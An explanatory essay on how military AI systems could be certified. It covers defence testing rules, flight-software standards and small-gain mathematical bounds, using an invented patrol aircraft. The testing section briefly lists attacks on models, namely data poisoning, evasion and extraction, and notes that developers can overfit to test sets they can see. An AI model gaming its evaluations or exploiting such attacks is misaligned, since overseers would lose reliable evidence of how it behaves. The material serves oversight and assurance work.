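# Certifying military AI: mathematical guarantees and audit trails

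## What would it mean to certify a military AI system?

Certification is a formal decision by a named authority that a specific system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Armed forces already make such decisions about aircraft. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2013) requires an airworthiness assessment for every aircraft the department owns, leases or uses, and requires the approving authority to be a general, an admiral or a civilian equivalent. The procedures behind these decisions were developed for hardware that engineers design part by part and software that programmers write line by line. Military systems now also contain learned models, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody wrote down the rules such a model follows, so it is hard to show that those rules are correct.

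An invented example will help. An air force wants to watch a border strip with an unmanned patrol aircraft. A learned flight controller moves the control surfaces. A learned detector searches the camera's video for vehicles and sends reports to a ground station. An airline route runs along one side of the patrol area and a neighbour's airspace lies on the other, so the aircraft must not stray. Before the first mission somebody has to decide whether to rely on three claims:

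- **Containment:** the aircraft stays inside its area.
- **Detection:** the detector finds vehicles at a stated rate.
- **Authorisation:** a named person authorises any consequential use of the detector's reports, such as sending soldiers to intercept a vehicle or directing fire at it.

### Certificates, test reports and promises

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses "certification" more broadly, for any attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. Its division of roles still applies to defence. An applicant controls the system and seeks the certificate, an assessor checks the system against the criteria, and a certifier issues the decision. For the patrol aircraft, these might be the manufacturer, a government test centre and the air force's airworthiness authority.

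The assessor provides assurance, which means justified confidence that the system has a stated property. The word also covers the work of producing that confidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risks. The framework doesn't set a level of performance or risk that a system must reach. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, because evidence alone can't settle that.

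Verification means checking that a system matches its specification, while validation means checking that a system built to that specification does what its users need. A system can pass verification but still fail validation. Suppose the specification has the patrol aircraft begin a turn when the boundary is 500 metres ahead. At 50 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, the turn takes up about 440 metres in still air. Testers confirm that the software starts the turn at 500 metres every time, so verification succeeds. But a tailwind of 15 metres per second carries the aircraft forward as it turns, and the turn then takes up about 670 metres. The aircraft ends up 170 metres outside its area even though the software did exactly what the specification required, a problem that validation should catch.

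Test and evaluation means running the system, or parts of it, in a laboratory, a simulator or the field, and judging the results against what users need. It supplies evidence for both verification and validation, as do mathematical analysis and inspection.

A certificate permits a use of a system and names the official who accepts the remaining risk. A test report only records how one version of the system behaved on certain days. A contractor's promise covers future behavior, but the contractor is selling the product, and the usual remedy for a broken promise is money. The Department of Defense's airworthiness directive separates assessment from approval. An assessment is a technical evaluation of data against criteria, and it need not end in approval. An approval also affirms that the appropriate authority has accepted the residual risk to crews, passengers and third parties. So a system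 can have a good test report and still be refused approval if nobody with the authority to accept the documented risk will accept it.

Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a certificate can be worthless. The certifier may issue it to a system that doesn't meet the criteria, or the system may meet criteria that don't measure what matters. The patrol aircraft's detector might be certified despite falling short of its required rate, or it might reach that rate on lorries when the smugglers ride motorcycles.

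### What a certifiable claim contains

An authority cannot certify that "the aircraft is safe" until someone makes the claim specific enough for evidence to count for or against it. The Department of Defense defines airworthiness as the property "of an air system configuration to safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved usage limits. That definition specifies a version, a property and a set of conditions. A complete claim has seven parts. The aircraft and figures below are invented.

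| Part | Containment | Detection | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Controller weights, autopilot software, airframe | Detector weights, camera, image processing | Ground-station software, written procedures, list of authorised people |
| Property | Never crosses the boundary | Finds at least 90% of vehicles, with at most one false report per flying hour | No consequential use of a report without a named person's prior approval |
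| Operating domain | Wind up to 15 metres per second, stated altitudes and payloads | Daylight, open farmland, listed vehicle types | All missions that use the detector's reports |
| Assumptions | Position error below 20 metres; control surfaces work | Test images resemble what the camera will see | Approvers have time to refuse; nobody shares a login |
| Confidence | Certainty, if the assumptions hold | 95% statistical confidence | Complete records, with independent checks on a sample |
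| Evidence | Mathematical analysis, flight tests | Trials on images kept out of training | Logs, exercises, interviews |
| Authority that accepts the remaining risk | Airworthiness authority | Official who approves operational use | Commander responsible for the mission |

The version matters more for a learned model than for an airframe. If engineers retrain the detector overnight on last week's video, nearly every weight changes, and by morning it is a different system with the same name. Kapusta and colleagues include retraining among the modifications a programme must control and call for reassessment after major changes.

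Operating domain and assumptions are easy to confuse. A daylight limit belongs in the domain because a crew can see that it is night and decide not to fly. A position error below 20 metres is an assumption on which the argument for containment depends, and it can stop being true without anyone noticing, for instance when an enemy feeds the receiver false satellite signals.

Confidence is also separate from the property. The property here is the detector's true detection rate, and the confidence level describes how far a trial has ruled out a rate below the required 90 percent. Suppose a detector finds 92 of 100 vehicles in a trial. A detector with a true rate of only 88 percent would find at least that many in about one such trial in seven, if each vehicle is an independent chance, so the result doesn't rule out a detector that falls short of the requirement.

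As for the last row, *System Safety* (2012), the Department of Defense's standard for managing hazards, requires the appropriate authority to accept known risks before anyone exposes people or equipment to them. For the two highest grades of risk, a representative of the users, who are the people in harm's way, must formally agree before the authority accepts the risk.

### Safety-critical and mission-critical functions

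Some functions need stronger claims than others. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) cites NASA definitions under which a function is safety-critical if a failure or design error could put human life at risk, and mission-critical if losing it could make the mission less effective. The Department of Defense's safety standard classifies an item as safety-critical if its failure could have "catastrophic" or "critical" results. Catastrophic results include death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The crash of an expensive unmanned aircraft can therefore count as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt.

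The flight controller is plainly safety-critical because of the airline route. The detector is harder to classify because the same weights can be put to different uses. If its reports only help analysts count traffic, a miss hinders the mission but harms no one. If a battery fires based on a report, a false detection can kill a family in a car, and a miss can leave soldiers driving into an ambush. The authorisation claim therefore belongs beside the two technical ones, because it governs whether a detector approved for counting traffic ends up being used to choose targets.

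### How flight software earns approval

The model for certifying software comes from airliners. For about two decades, the main way to get regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft was to comply with a standard called DO-178B (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011.

DO-178C scales the required work to the harm a software failure could cause. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, engineers place the software in one of five categories, from "catastrophic", where a failure could cause multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, to "no effect". These categories correspond to levels A to E, and each level has its own objectives for requirements, design, coding, tracing and verification.

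Tracing matters most here. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at level A, the developer must link four layers: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements, and source code. Every requirement must lead to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code that leads to no requirement counts as a fault in the certification, even if it works perfectly.

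For a conventional autopilot on the patrol aircraft, the system requirement might be "remain inside the area". A high-level software requirement derived from it would be to start a turn at a set distance from the boundary, and a low-level one would specify how the software computes that distance and how often. About twenty lines of code would compute it, and a few tests would place a simulated aircraft just inside and just outside the trigger distance. An inspector can trace any of those lines back to the requirement it serves. If the aircraft strays, investigators can follow the same links to find the mistake.

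The Department of Defense concedes in its safety standard that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The standard therefore grades software by the severity of a possible mishap and by how much control the software has, from full autonomy down to no safety role. The grade determines how rigorously the software must be analysed and tested. The patrol aircraft's controller would get the most demanding grade, even if an independent safety mechanism had time to intervene. That grade requires analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing.

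### Why a trained network breaks the tracing

A small neural network computes something like

$$f_\theta(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the input (an image, say, as a list of numbers) and $\theta$ stands for all the weights in $W_1, b_1, W_2, b_2$. Training searches for weights that make the average error over $n$ examples small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

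with $y_i$ the right answer for example $i$ and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong the output is. Real detectors have many more layers and millions of weights, but the recipe is the same.

A requirement such as "the detector shall recognise a lorry half hidden by trees" cannot be traced to any line of code. The code only multiplies and adds, and it could equally run a network that recognises cats. The requirement enters only through pictures of half-hidden lorries among the training examples. These pictures adjust a great many weights at once, and the same weights also have to serve for lorries in the open, shadows and barns. Tracing backward is even harder, because no one can say which requirement a given weight implements. A rule against code without a requirement would therefore rule out either the whole network or none of it. Santhanam and colleagues write that "data is the new specification"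 and add that such a system has no simple definition of a bug.

Test coverage is also of little use for neural networks. Testers of conventional software measure which lines and branches their tests have run, so they can see what remains unchecked. In a neural network, a single image runs through almost all the code. Coverage is therefore nearly complete after one test, but testers can learn almost nothing from it about how the network will handle the next image.

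Non-determinism, meaning that the same input can give different outputs, isn't the root problem, though Zietsman puts much of the blame on it. It is a real difficulty for language models that pick words partly at random. But even if engineers freeze the patrol aircraft's detector so that it always returns the same answer for the same image, they still can't say which requirement any weight serves.

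The aviation industry has known about the gap for years. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a statement of concerns from the engineering society SAE, examined how and why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have since worked on a replacement standard for learned components. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication; Zietsman gives December 2026. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), however, researchers have shown that selected applications of learned systems, including a runway-sign classifier, are compatible with the older standards up to level C. Level C is the middle of five levels, two below the level for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

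This leaves an awkward choice for the patrol aircraft's controller under the military standard. The programme could analyse the code that runs the network and declare the task complete, but it would learn almost nothing about how the aircraft will fly. Or it could admit that the analysis is incomplete. The Department of Defense's rule would then require it to record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager would have to either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of that risk. The aircraft could therefore still fly without the missing evidence if the risk were formally accepted.

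### What is different about defence

A defence ministry may buy, fly and certify the same aircraft, whereas a civil aviation regulator neither buys nor flies the airliners it certifies. In Italy one directorate, the DAAA, procures aircraft for the armed forces, and its *AER(EP).P-516* (2025) also sets the criteria for their airworthiness requirements. Military requirements are also more flexible than civil ones. The European Defence Agency's *EMACC Guidebook* describes the certification basis (the set of requirements that an aircraft must meet) as bespoke for each military type and role. This is reasonable because no civil category fits an aircraft meant to fly low under fire, but it means that the customer helps to set the requirements its own aircraft must meet. Cihon and colleagues warn that a conflict of interest arises when applicant and certifier are the same, and they suggest audits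 and liability as partial remedies. The US Department of Defense tries to separate the roles internally by requiring an airworthiness organisation "sufficiently independent" of the acquisition programme and of operational influence. That helps, though the organisation and the programme still answer to the same Secretary.

Secrecy weakens outside checks on military AI systems. Certification exists largely to inform people who can't look inside a system, and Cihon and colleagues want independent assessors to gather their own evidence. When the test data are classified, only people with clearances can do that, and Santhanam and colleagues note that clearance rules for people and facilities can limit the skills available to a project. The certificate's limits may also need to be kept secret, because a smuggler could exploit a warning the crew needs, such as "not valid in fog".

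A civil certifier worries about hazards such as rare weather and worn parts, but a military certifier must also consider an enemy who looks for weaknesses in the system. Kapusta and colleagues list among the threats to military AI small changes to an image that fool a classifier and false data planted during training. An average detection rate offers little protection against an opponent who can choose the conditions. Suppose one vehicle in twenty in the trials sat under a particular camouflage net, and the detector missed all of those while finding 98 percent of the rest. Its overall rate would be 93 percent, which is above the requirement, but the rate would fall to zero if the enemy put that net over every vehicle.

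Finally, stopping isn't always safe. A factory robot that detects a fault can usually switch itself off. But if the patrol aircraft turns for home whenever its controller meets something unfamiliar, it may leave a convoy unwatched at the worst moment, and if it lands at once, it may land among the people it was watching. Withholding certification can also harm people when the alternative is a crewed aircraft or no patrol at all. The Department of Defense's directive allows for this. Where a timely assessment is not feasible, it requires airworthiness authorities to give commanders a way to fly the mission with prudent measures against the risk. A commander might therefore fly the patrol aircraft without the assessment, with less evidence than the certifier wanted and less time to weigh it.

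## What do defence authorities require today?

The United States requires tests, documents and signatures before it fields a military AI system. None of its main rules requires a mathematical proof. Which rules apply depends on what the system is for and how engineers built it, so the patrol aircraft would face one set while it only takes pictures and another once somebody fires on what it sees. (The Trump administration has rebranded the Department of Defense as the Department of War. Older rules keep the old name.)

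### Weapons that choose their own targets

The best-known rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that a person has selected. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the patrol aircraft unless someone arms the aircraft or connects its reports to a weapon.

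If an artillery battery started firing on the basis of those reports, the detector would arguably be part of a weapon system. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify potential targets and point them out to a person, provided that the person still decides what to engage. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that the definition needs updating to cover it.

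Every weapon of either kind must go through verification and validation, then developmental and operational testing under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Its makers must follow the hazard standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E). Lawyers must check that acquiring it is consistent with domestic and international law.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, certain non-lethal ones, and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or unmanned vehicles by engaging objects rather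 than people. If the patrol aircraft were armed, and picked out and attacked smugglers' lorries by itself, it would need both rounds of approval.

At the second round, officials must verify seven things, including that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, a monitoring regime is in place, and a legal review is complete. Trained users must have clear ways to switch functions on and off. Testers must also have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick correction is sensible in wartime, but a corrected network is no longer the version the officials approved. The directive calls for a new review when changes to the algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" and fall outside the earlier approval. It gives no measure of difference, so somebody has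 to judge whether the old approval still covers a retrained detector.

The directive also does not state how reliable a system must be. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence", and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary explains this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The research under secretary must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. The three officials decide what is acceptable when they sign.

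In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver, a provision that Human Rights Watch (2023) counts among the directive's significant loopholes. The waiver lifts only the senior reviews; other parts of the directive still require testing and a legal review of the weapon. It is hard to find out how often officials have used the waiver. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an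 entry in a database of AI laws.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department says in a statement that, under Directive 3000.09, a human has always been in the loop. The statement also places responsibility for lawful use on people and the chain of command rather than on software. The directive actually requires that commanders and users be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could arguably meet that requirement by choosing when and where to activate a weapon, without seeing the individual targets. The difference matters more now that military planners are considering full autonomy. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 raises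 the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets.

A revision of the directive is overdue. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) ordered an update on 5 June 2026, to be completed within 90 days and followed by yearly reviews. The deadline fell in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post investigation.

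### Tests for learned models

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), deals more directly with the problem of trained networks. It applies to unarmed systems as well as weapons. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Live fire testing measures how well it survives attack and, for a weapon, how lethal it is.

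The manual distinguishes four sets of data. For the patrol aircraft's detector, engineers would fit the weights to a training set of labelled images. They would use a validation set, drawn from the same population, to adjust settings such as how fast the network learns. A test set, shared by developers and testers, would measure the finished detector. Testers would then run the detector on an independent test set that has no images in common with the other sets and that the developers never see.

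This last set guards against the common problem of overfitting. A developer who can see the test images may, without intending to cheat, keep adjusting the detector until it passes, and end up with one that works well only on those images. The independent set must also contain examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. For a border patrol, these might include motorcycles, unfamiliar camouflage and images from a camera with a cracked lens.

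Test plans must include measures such as precision and recall:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of vehicles correctly reported, $FP$ the number of false reports and $FN$ the number of vehicles missed. Both measures are easy to misread. Precision, for example, depends on how common vehicles are where the detector is used. Take a detector that finds 90 percent of vehicles and makes one false report per flying hour. On a test range with 30 vehicles an hour, it makes 27 true reports for each false one, so its precision is 96 percent. On a quiet border with one vehicle every five hours, the same detector makes on average 0.9 true reports for every five false ones, and its precision falls to about 15 percent. Soldiers who drive out to check its reports there will find no vehicle more than four times out of five. The manual therefore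 requires independent test data that represent the operating conditions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) likewise cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and recommends that programme offices revise their metrics with testers and users as they go.

Live fire testers must attack the model as an enemy would. The manual lists data poisoning (corrupting the data used to build or test a model), evasion (deceiving the finished model), interrogation (querying it to obtain information) and extraction. The programme must also supply a plan for monitoring the system after fielding, along with model cards and data cards, short documents on what a model can do, where it fails and where its data came from. Testers are to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to the training data and the trained weights.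 Without that access, they would largely have to trust the manufacturer's results.

The manual sets no minimum score. Its one sentence on certification makes the programme manager responsible for completing any certifications that other rules require.

The manual also leaves out some of the systems that most need testing. It focuses on supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It therefore covers the detector that counts lorries but may not cover the flight controller, because engineers commonly train such controllers by reinforcement learning, letting them try manoeuvres in a simulator and rewarding the good ones. The military's AI testing procedures would then not cover a component whose failure could cause a collision with an airliner. Airworthiness rules would still apply to the controller,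 with the same difficulty of tracing a requirement to a weight.

Two other Department of Defense publications cover testing during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) addresses systems that run with little or no human involvement, but it is guidance rather than a requirement. Manual 5000.103 covers cyber testing for all of the department's systems, according to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026).

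### Security, benchmarks and code written by AI

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 covers the security of AI, not its performance. It directs the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, including source code, model weights and training data, and to impose it on contractors through procurement rules. *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026), a lawyer's summary of the section, lists poisoned data, tampering and accidental exposure among the risks the framework must address. The patrol aircraft's manufacturer might have to guard the detector's weights and check that nobody had planted false images in the training set, but complying wouldn't show that the detector finds vehicles.

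Congress set no deadline for the framework but required a status report by 16 June 2026. The framework may take a long time, since the existing scheme it extends, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification for defence contractors, began with the authorisation act for fiscal 2020 and became final in autumn 2025.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited proposals by 24 March 2026 for a procurement programme called "Mystic Depot". It asked for an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to any AI model, runs it through tasks and scores the results. According to ExecutiveGov, vendors must also supply methods for writing hard-to-game benchmarks at unclassified, secret and top secret levels. Michael Peck, a defence journalist, reports that the harness must simulate degraded networks and launch automated attacks on the model.

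Mystic Depot must also compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. For the vehicle detector, this comparison could matter more than its own score. If analysts trust the detector so much that they stop watching the video, they may find fewer vehicles with it than they did alone. Mystic Depot would let the government detect this, but buying test equipment doesn't oblige any programme to pass the test.

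The software instruction in force since 8 September 2026, *Accelerated Mission Software*, governs developers who use AI to write code. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input. The code must undergo review and security testing of the same or similar rigour as handwritten code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If an engineer had a coding assistant rewrite the patrol aircraft's turn calculation, someone would have to approve the change, and the record would show which assistant wrote it. These requirements make the tools used to build software traceable, but they don't explain what any weight in the detector does.

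| Rule or programme | Test | Document | Signature or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (weapons) | Developmental and operational tests in realistic conditions | Legal review | Three senior officials, twice, for autonomous weapons that aren't exempt |
| Manual 5000.101 (mainly supervised learning) | Independent test data; attacks on the model | Model cards, data cards, monitoring plan | Director of operational testing approves exceptions for programmes under oversight |
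| *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E) | Software testing graded by severity and degree of control | Record of hazards and risks | Appropriate authority accepts the remaining risk |
| Section 1513 (contractors) | No performance test | Security framework, still to be written into contracts | None specified |
| *Accelerated Mission Software* | Code review and security testing | Record of AI models, versions and datasets | A person approves AI-generated changes to critical functions |
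| Mystic Depot (procurement) | Benchmarks, simulated attacks, human-AI comparisons | Evaluation reports | None |

A proof could count as evidence under several of these rules, since verification can include mathematical analysis. But a manufacturer would gain little formal credit for one, because no rule in the table distinguishes a bound that holds for every input from good test results.

### The dispute over speed

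With no fixed pass mark, much depends on how well testers do their work and how long officials wait for the results. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to shorten the wait. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from statute. It also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, within 30 days of their release. Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are department policy, so the board seems able to waive parts of both, although federal law requires some operational testing.

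Officials argue that waiting also leads to deaths. They make this argument most plainly in a memo on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November. A base is exposed while it waits for permission to use its counter-drone equipment, so the memo requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, according to the department's release, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If an authority hasn't acted within 30 days, the applicant must notify the Secretary's office.

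The memo also changes officials' incentives, since they can expect blame for approving a faulty system but usually not for letting an application sit. Under the new policy a refusal needs a signed explanation, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports, and approvers must issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. They must reuse test results from other services, and may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. These rules are reasonable for a jammer or a gun. For a learned model, it is again hard to decide whether retraining counts as a material change, and a manufacturer in a hurry will prefer that it doesn't count.

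Critics accept part of this. The War on the Rocks article calls the barriers that the Pentagon removed "long overdue for removal", but argues that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Responsible AI office, which took on much of the assurance work, began writing clearer test processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff. Meanwhile, on 1 May, the department increased the number of authorised suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or funding to it.

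The same article reports that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Claude is generative AI, which Manual 5000.101 excludes. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when it correctly identified objects 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the current system, but they show why someone independent should measure its accuracy again. The article finds no independent benchmarking infrastructure in the department that could do this.

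The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The counter-drone memo speeds up approvals for network access, radio frequencies, weapons safety and legal review. War on the Rocks also finds that permission to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time its maker may have updated the model several times. Officials could cut much of this paperwork delay without skipping any performance tests. But interim approval depends on testing that shows the risk is manageable. The critics have the stronger argument here, because faster approvals require more testers and the department has been losing them.

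The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found similar gaps. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction. The division that helps to teach them was short of staff, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026.

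Testing may also become less independent. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered work towards a new command for autonomous warfare, under a memo that calls for an acquisition process built on rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would create a similar command and give it its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Users would then have more say in the tests, which should make the tests more realistic, but the same four-star officer might be responsible both for fielding the systems quickly and for reporting that they aren't ready.

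### Rules outside the United States

Britain has a directive for military AI, JSP 936, and India has an evaluation framework for its armed forces. NATO and the European Defence Agency have worked on what would make military AI trustworthy. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the logging duty in Article 12 does not apply to them. The patrol aircraft's manufacturer would lose that exemption if it sold the same detector to a civilian customer.

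A treaty could bind many armed forces at once. Governments have been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Earlier drafts required such systems to work predictably and reliably, which a state could hardly have shown without testing. RTVI, citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had both words removed on 4 September 2026, the last day of a closed session, along with a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The Post's account relies on three people familiar with the talks. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

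The American position is odd because the United States was resisting an international version of a standard it already applies at home, where Directive 3000.09 makes reliability one of the principles for AI in weapons. In Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch predicts that weak rules will lead to more civilian casualties and less accountability. Richard Lennane of the Red Cross points out there that global treaties have changed how states use chemical weapons and landmines. The draft remains advisory. The agenda for the review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 included whether to give the process a formal mandate that could lead to a binding agreement.

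The closest model for a certification standard is in civil aviation. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has made proposals for machine learning. An airworthiness authority could adopt for the patrol aircraft's controller ARP6983/ED-324, the SAE and EUROCAE standard due in 2026. The authority would still need separate evidence of how the aircraft copes with jamming and deception.

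## What is an operator-theoretic guarantee?

An operator-theoretic guarantee models a system as an operator, a mathematical map from input signals to output signals, and bounds what the operator can do to any admissible input. No certification standard has this name. Aevion, a vendor of controls for AI agents, also advertises an "operator-theoretic approach to governance", but this claim about its own product is untested.

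A bound on the operator covers every gust up to a stated size, whereas test flights show only how the patrol aircraft behaved in the gusts it met. The wider coverage is valuable when an enemy can choose the conditions. But someone has to prove the bound, and the proof depends on assumptions that can fail in flight.

### Gain, Lipschitz constant and contraction

A norm expresses the size of a signal as a single number. If $e(t)$ is the aircraft's distance from its planned track at time $t$, the peak norm of $e$ is the largest distance at any moment of the flight:

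$$\|e\| = \sup_{t\ge 0}|e(t)|.$$

The gain of an operator $H$ is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$g(H)=\sup_{u\neq 0}\frac{\|H(u)\|}{\|u\|},\qquad L(H)=\sup_{u\neq v}\frac{\|H(u)-H(v)\|}{\|u-v\|}.$$

Engineers usually compute both over a stated region of inputs, because few real systems have useful bounds over all inputs.

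The gain and the Lipschitz constant can be far apart. For example, a controller might move the rudder half a degree left when the aircraft is 10.0 metres off track and half a degree right when it is 10.1 metres off. The output at these points is only about 0.05 degrees per metre of deviation, so the gain can be small. But the Lipschitz constant is at least 10 degrees per metre, because the rudder moves a whole degree over a tenth of a metre. A trained network can contain abrupt changes like this, and they can't be detected from its gain alone.

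A contraction is an operator with a Lipschitz constant $\kappa$ below one. Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 concerns a contraction $T$ that maps a complete space (one with no missing limit points) into itself. Exactly one point $x^*$ satisfies $T(x^*)=x^*$, and repeated application of $T$ approaches it from any starting point $x_0$:

$$\|x_k-x^*\|\le\kappa^k\,\|x_0-x^*\|.$$

Repeatedly applying $T(x)=0.9x+2$, starting from zero, gives 2, then 3.8, then 5.42, rising towards 20. The results also approach 20 if the starting value is 1,000, but they fall towards it.

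### The patrol aircraft's control loop

The learned controller moves the control surfaces in response to the aircraft's deviation from its track. The bare airframe has no finite gain, because a rudder held one degree over carries the aircraft further off track the longer it stays there. Engineers can get around this by treating the controller as a simple steering law, which they can analyse by hand, plus whatever the network does differently.

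Let $C$ be the network's departure from the steering law, which turns metres of deviation into extra degrees of control-surface movement. Let $A$ be the aircraft flying under the steering law, which turns those extra degrees back into metres of deviation. Let $d$ be the deviation that gusts would cause under the steering law alone. As long as these effects add up, the actual deviation satisfies

$$e = d + A(C(e)).$$

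The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and each operator enlarges its input by at most its gain. So

$$\|e\|\le\|d\|+g_A\,g_C\,\|e\|,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \|e\|\le\frac{\|d\|}{1-g_A\,g_C}\quad\text{if } g_A\,g_C<1.$$

This is the main idea of the small-gain theorem, which the control theorist George Zames published in 1966. If the product of the gains around a feedback loop is below one, a bounded disturbance produces a bounded error. Subtracting $g_A g_C\|e\|$ from both sides only makes sense if $\|e\|$ is finite, which is part of what the theorem has to prove. The proof therefore starts with only the first $T$ seconds of the flight, when the error is still finite. Neither component reacts to future inputs, so the same bound holds for those seconds. Since the bound doesn't depend on $T$, it holds for the whole flight.

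Say $C$ has a gain of 0.6 degrees per metre and $A$ a gain of 1.5 metres per degree. The product is 0.9, so a 2-metre disturbance produces at most $2/(1-0.9)=20$ metres of error. In the worst case the loop returns 1.8 metres of the original 2, then 1.62 metres of that 1.8, and the series $2+1.8+1.62+\cdots$ adds up to 20 metres.

The bound grows slowly at first and then very fast as the product approaches one:

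| Gain of the learned part | Product with 1.5 | Largest error from a 2-metre disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 3.6 metres |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 8 metres |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 20 metres |
| 0.64 | 0.96 | 50 metres |
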